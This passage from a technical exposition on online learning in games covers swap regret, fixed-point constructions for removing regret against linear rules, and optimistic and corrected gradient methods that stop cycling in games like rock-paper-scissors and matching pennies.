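Whenever tails is likely, player 1 moves all probability to C. When heads becomes likely again, A and A⁻ both do much better than C, so the gradient raises both their probabilities. The probability of A⁻ climbs to about 39% before C's reaches zero, then slowly falls, and returns to zero once tails becomes likely again. This repeats on every lap. Solving the motion piece by piece gives A⁻ a long-run average probability of about 15%, whatever strategy player 1 starts with.

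Every valid guarantee for gradient learners must be consistent with this distribution of play, whatever the degree of the potential behind it. The remaining regret against replacing A⁻ with A is about 0.015.

Full correlated equilibrium does exclude strictly dominated actions, since replacing one with the strategy that dominates it is a linear rule with a positive gain. Piliouras and colleagues point out that we can infer little about how play moves from day to day, even from convergence to correlated equilibrium. They construct a game with six players and two actions each in which exponential weights in continuous time approaches the correlated equilibria at the rate 1/T, while the strategies are chaotic. The chaos requires each player to start from the same strategy as a mirror-image partner. In their simulations, tiny differences between partners grew until play left the chaotic region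 and settled into one of several cycles on the boundary, depending on the differences.

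## Choosing a learning rule when the remaining regret matters

A player dissatisfied with gradient learning may want either to remove the lasting regret against rules like the upgrade rule or to stop cycling. These goals call for different changes to the learning rule. In matching pennies, for example, gradient learners cycle forever even though they have no lasting regret against any linear rule.

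How much the lasting regret matters depends on the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, vanishing external regret guarantees a player the value of the game on average, so any regret against the upgrade rule is only extra payoff the player missed. In other games, an opponent who knows the learning rule may be able to manipulate the learner. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* cites work showing that low swap regret protects against this. For mixed strategies, swap regret and linear swap regret are the same.

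### Learning over transformations

The standard way to remove regret against linear rules comes from Gordon, Greenwald and Marks (2008), in *No-Regret Learning in Convex Games*. The learner keeps a current transformation P instead of a current strategy. Each round has four steps:

1. Find a strategy x that P leaves unchanged, so that Px = x.
2. Play x and observe the utility gradient v.
3. Credit every transformation Q with the payoff it would have earned in this round, ⟨Qx, v⟩.
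4. Pass these payoffs to an ordinary learner with low external regret, which treats transformations as its strategies and returns the next P.

Step 1 always has a solution, because a continuous map from a convex, closed and bounded set to itself has a fixed point. When the map is multiplication by a matrix whose columns are probability distributions, finding one means solving linear equations.

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the current P is the upgrade rule. Its fixed point is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the player plays that strategy. Upgrading it leaves it unchanged, so the rule gains nothing in this round, whatever the opponent does. If both players had instead played (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the rule would have gained 1/16. If P applies the upgrade rule half the time and plays paper the other half, its fixed point has probability 1/7 for rock, 4/7 for paper and 2/7 for scissors, and P again gains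 nothing.

Other transformations can still gain. But since x = Px, the gain from Q in this round is

⟨Qx − x, v⟩ = ⟨Qx − Px, v⟩

The right-hand side is how much better the learner in step 4 would have done by choosing Q instead of P. Summing over all rounds shows that the player's linear swap regret equals that learner's external regret over transformations. *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, 2024) sets out this identity.

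The construction works because it moves the deviation field from the triangle, where the upgrade rule's field has curl, to the space of matrices. There the upgrade rule is a single point Q, and the field Q − P is the gradient of −½‖P − Q‖², so the guarantee for gradient learners against a fixed strategy applies to Q.

If the learner in step 4 uses projected gradient ascent, the bound GD√T from the section on discrete steps applies to rock-paper-scissors. Any two transformations are at most D = √6 apart, and the gradient with respect to P, the matrix vxᵀ, has length at most G = √2. Total linear swap regret is therefore at most √(12T), or about 3.5√T. Over 40,000 rounds, the average regret per round is below 0.018 against any opponent, compared with 1/4 on the largest circle under plain gradient dynamics.

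The matrix vxᵀ also shows how the learner picks up a pattern that a gradient learner misses. Each action's column of P moves along v in proportion to that action's probability. When both players play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), v points towards paper, and the rock column moves twice as far towards paper as the other two.

The fixed point can be approximate. Gordon and colleagues allow an error of 1/√t in round t, which adds only a term of order √T to the total regret.

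### What it costs

The table gives total linear swap regret after T rounds, leaving out constants. The last two rows also leave out factors that grow with the size of the game, and the third row leaves out a logarithmic factor.

| Strategies | Opponents | Total regret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixtures of d actions | any | √(Td log d) | *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* |
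| any convex set in d dimensions | any | d√T | *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* |
| a polytope given by linear inequalities | all use the same rule | T^(1/3) | *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* |
| plans in a game with successive moves and hidden information | all use the same rule | log T | *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* |

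For mixed strategies, step 4 is easy, because the only conditions on P are that its entries are nonnegative and each column sums to 1. On other convex sets, the transformations are the affine maps that send the set into itself, and even recognising one can be hard. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that an algorithm that can only test whether given points belong to the set may need a number of tests exponential in the dimension d. For example, the map x → −x sends a ball centred at the origin into itself, but this fails if a cap is sliced off the ball, and the cap could be in exponentially many places.

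The solution works because the player only needs a fixed point. For any affine map, a computer can quickly find either a fixed point in the set or a linear condition that this map violates and every valid map satisfies. The learner adds each such condition to its list and continues. According to the 2026 paper on response-based approachability, the resulting regret is at least of order d⁴√T.

The 2026 algorithm brings this down to d√T without learning over transformations. The regret against every affine rule depends only on two averages over the rounds, those of vxᵀ and v. If a player who always gave the best reply to v could have produced the same averages, no affine rule would have increased the player's payoff. The algorithm tracks the accumulated error, which is the difference from such averages summed over the rounds. In each round it solves a small zero-sum game to find a strategy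 whose new error makes an angle of at least 90° with the accumulated error, whatever v turns out to be. By Pythagoras, the accumulated error then grows only like √T.

When T is at least of order d⁴, no algorithm can improve on d√T regret for every convex set. In the proof, one part of the player's strategy lies in a diamond-shaped set and the other in a cube. If the player stays near a few corners of the diamond, regret there is large. If the player moves among many corners, rules chosen in hindsight can use those moves to gain more in the cube. The algorithm that achieves the upper bound first reshapes the set so that the largest ellipsoid inside it becomes a ball. This step can be slow, and the paper does not include it in the running time.

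The faster rates in the last two rows, from late 2026, come from combining the four-step construction with a learner that predicts its next payoffs from the last ones. The predictions are good when everyone's strategies change slowly, but fixed points can jump even when the transformation barely changes. For example, a transformation that keeps the player's strategy with probability 99% and applies the upgrade rule with probability 1% has its fixed point at the centre. If "always play paper" replaces the upgrade rule, the matrix barely changes, but the fixed point moves to the paper corner. With a 10% chance of a reset to the centre, the second fixed point is only 8% of the way from the centre to the corner. The reset adds some regret, and balancing the two effects gives T^(1/3). In both settings, the learner uses a penalty that treats changes to tiny entries of the matrix as large moves.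 In games with successive moves, *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier* proves that, with this penalty, the tree structure of the players' plans keeps the fixed points stable without a reset.

For finite games with an explicit list of actions, the same paper cites a 2026 result by Mai in which total swap regret stays below a constant no matter how long play lasts. This result also requires every player to use the rule.

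Outside the case of mixed strategies with linear payoffs, a learner needs exponentially many rounds in d to guarantee small average regret against all rules, including nonlinear ones. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*.

### Zero regret without rest

If every player's linear swap regret vanishes, average play approaches correlated equilibrium. This is a special case of a theorem in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on Φ-regret. Rock-paper-scissors has only one correlated equilibrium, in which each of the nine pairs of actions has probability 1/9.

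Play can match this distribution exactly without settling. Two gradient learners match it on every lap if player 2 starts at the centre and player 1 does not, in which case their ellipses flatten into line segments. From low swap regret we can therefore infer how often each combination comes up, but not whether the strategies have settled.

### Turning a circle into a spiral

The learning rule must add a pull towards the equilibrium to stop the motion itself. For example, when the payoffs are xy and −xy, the game field is (y, −x), and plain gradient learners circle the equilibrium at the origin clockwise.

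Letcher and colleagues add a correction built from R, the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian. In terms of payoffs, the players follow F + λRF, where F is the game field and λ a positive number. Here R has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so RF = (−x, −y) and the corrected field is

(y − λx, −x − λy)

The first part still moves the players around the origin, while the second moves them straight toward it, so their distance to the origin shrinks like e^(−λt). With the correction, player 1 follows the gradient against the strategy player 2 will have after a time λ, which is about y − λx, instead of against the current strategy y.

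Optimistic learners get a similar pull from their own past gradients. Each steps along twice its current gradient minus its previous one. The difference between the two gradients is approximately ηRF for a step size η, so an optimistic step is close to a corrected step with λ = η. The table shows how the distance from the origin changes with η = 0.1.

| Learning rule | Change in distance per lap |
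|---|---|
| plain gradient steps, both players at once | grows by 37% |
| optimistic steps | shrinks by 27% |
| antisymmetric correction, λ = 0.1 | shrinks by 27% |
| antisymmetric correction, λ = 1 | shrinks about 280-fold |

In this game, optimistic play converges for any step size below 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. Its pull toward the equilibrium comes from the finite size of the steps, so it weakens as they get smaller, while the antisymmetric correction keeps its strength.

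The two methods also need different information. Player 1's correction uses player 2's gradient and the second derivatives of both payoffs, so it suits someone who trains all the players at once. Letcher and colleagues designed the correction for competing neural networks, where it adds about two gradient computations per step. An optimistic learner needs only its own gradients.

In rock-paper-scissors, stopping the cycle also removes the lasting regret. Two optimistic learners who both start at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) with η = 0.1 get 43% closer to the centre on each lap. Their total regret against the upgrade rule levels off at about 2.2, while plain projected gradient ascent with the same step size eventually adds about 0.28 of regret every round.

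Whether optimism reduces the remaining regret depends on the opponent. Away from the edges of the strategy set, if an optimistic and a plain learner receive the same gradients, their strategies differ only by the step size η times the change in the gradient since the start. An adversary who can lead a plain gradient learner around a loop can therefore lead an optimistic one around nearly the same loop, and with small steps the lasting regret is almost the same. The four-step construction does not have this weakness.

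### Settling in the wrong place

Convergence also depends on the game. Letcher and colleagues cite a 2018 proof that an optimistic method approximately converges in two-player zero-sum games with bilinear payoffs. But in the variant of rock-paper-scissors where a draw is worse than a loss, which is not zero-sum, the gap between two gradient learners grows exponentially, and optimistic steps speed up that growth.

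For the antisymmetric correction, Letcher and colleagues prove convergence in general games only from starting points near a stable fixed point, meaning a point where F is zero, the Jacobian J is invertible, and its symmetric part S has no positive eigenvalue. The proof also requires λ, which scales the correction, to be less than 4 divided by the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S.

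They also give an example in which the correction leads play to a bad point. In terms of payoffs, it is

u₁ = εx²/2 + xy and u₂ = εy²/2 − xy

with ε small and positive. Plain gradient learners spiral outwards, and rightly so, because at the origin each player's payoff is at its lowest in their own strategy. The correction changes the rate of growth from ε to ε − λ, so any λ above ε draws play into the origin. Player 1 then earns 0 forever, although x = 1 would have earned ε/2. Play has stopped moving, and the player has lasting regret even against a fixed strategy. Letcher and colleagues derive a test for the sign of λ, which in this example makes it negative and pushes play away from the origin.

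### Matching pennies with a coordinator

Ahunbay stops the cycling in matching pennies by requiring zero regret against more deviations. Let x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1, be the players' strategies, with gradients −x₂ for player 1 and x₁ for player 2. The usual deviations push one player towards an end of the interval. None of them gains anything on average if play is spread evenly around a circle, so requiring zero regret against them does not rule out cycles.

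Ahunbay adds deviations that move one player towards the other's current strategy or its negative. Two of them are enough to rule out the circle. One shifts player 1 by −x₁ − x₂ and the other shifts player 2 by x₁ − x₂. Their combined gain is

(−x₁ − x₂)(−x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)x₁ = x₁² + x₂²

This is the squared distance from the equilibrium, so a distribution against which neither deviation gains must put all its weight on the equilibrium.

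A central program with access to both strategies can find this distribution. It records the average gain of each deviation field over the points chosen so far, weights the fields by their positive gains, and picks a point where the weighted sum of the fields is zero. For these fields, that means minimising a convex quadratic function. As in the four-step construction, the weighted sum gains nothing at the new point, which keeps the recorded gains from building up. With Ahunbay's eight fields, the general bound puts the average squared distance from equilibrium below 23/√t after t steps, so after a million steps at most about 9% of the points can be more than 0.5 from equilibrium. The bound still allows occasional points far from equilibrium, although Ahunbay's introduction describes the result as convergence of the last iterate.

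Ahunbay suggests that a centralised algorithm may therefore need neither optimism nor second-order corrections. In this example, however, the chosen fields already contain the correction. Together, the two deviations form the vector (−x₂ − x₁, x₁ − x₂), which is F + λRF for this game with λ = 1.

The program also needs an actual fixed point, because the weighted gain could be positive if the program let play circulate along the weighted field and recorded the whole loop. When the weighted field is the game field itself, that gain is the average squared speed.

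The same fact limits how far the method extends. If the list included every smooth field, it would include the game field, and zero regret would mean that no player moves. The program would then have to find an approximate local Nash equilibrium, and Ahunbay notes that no polynomial-time algorithm for this is known.
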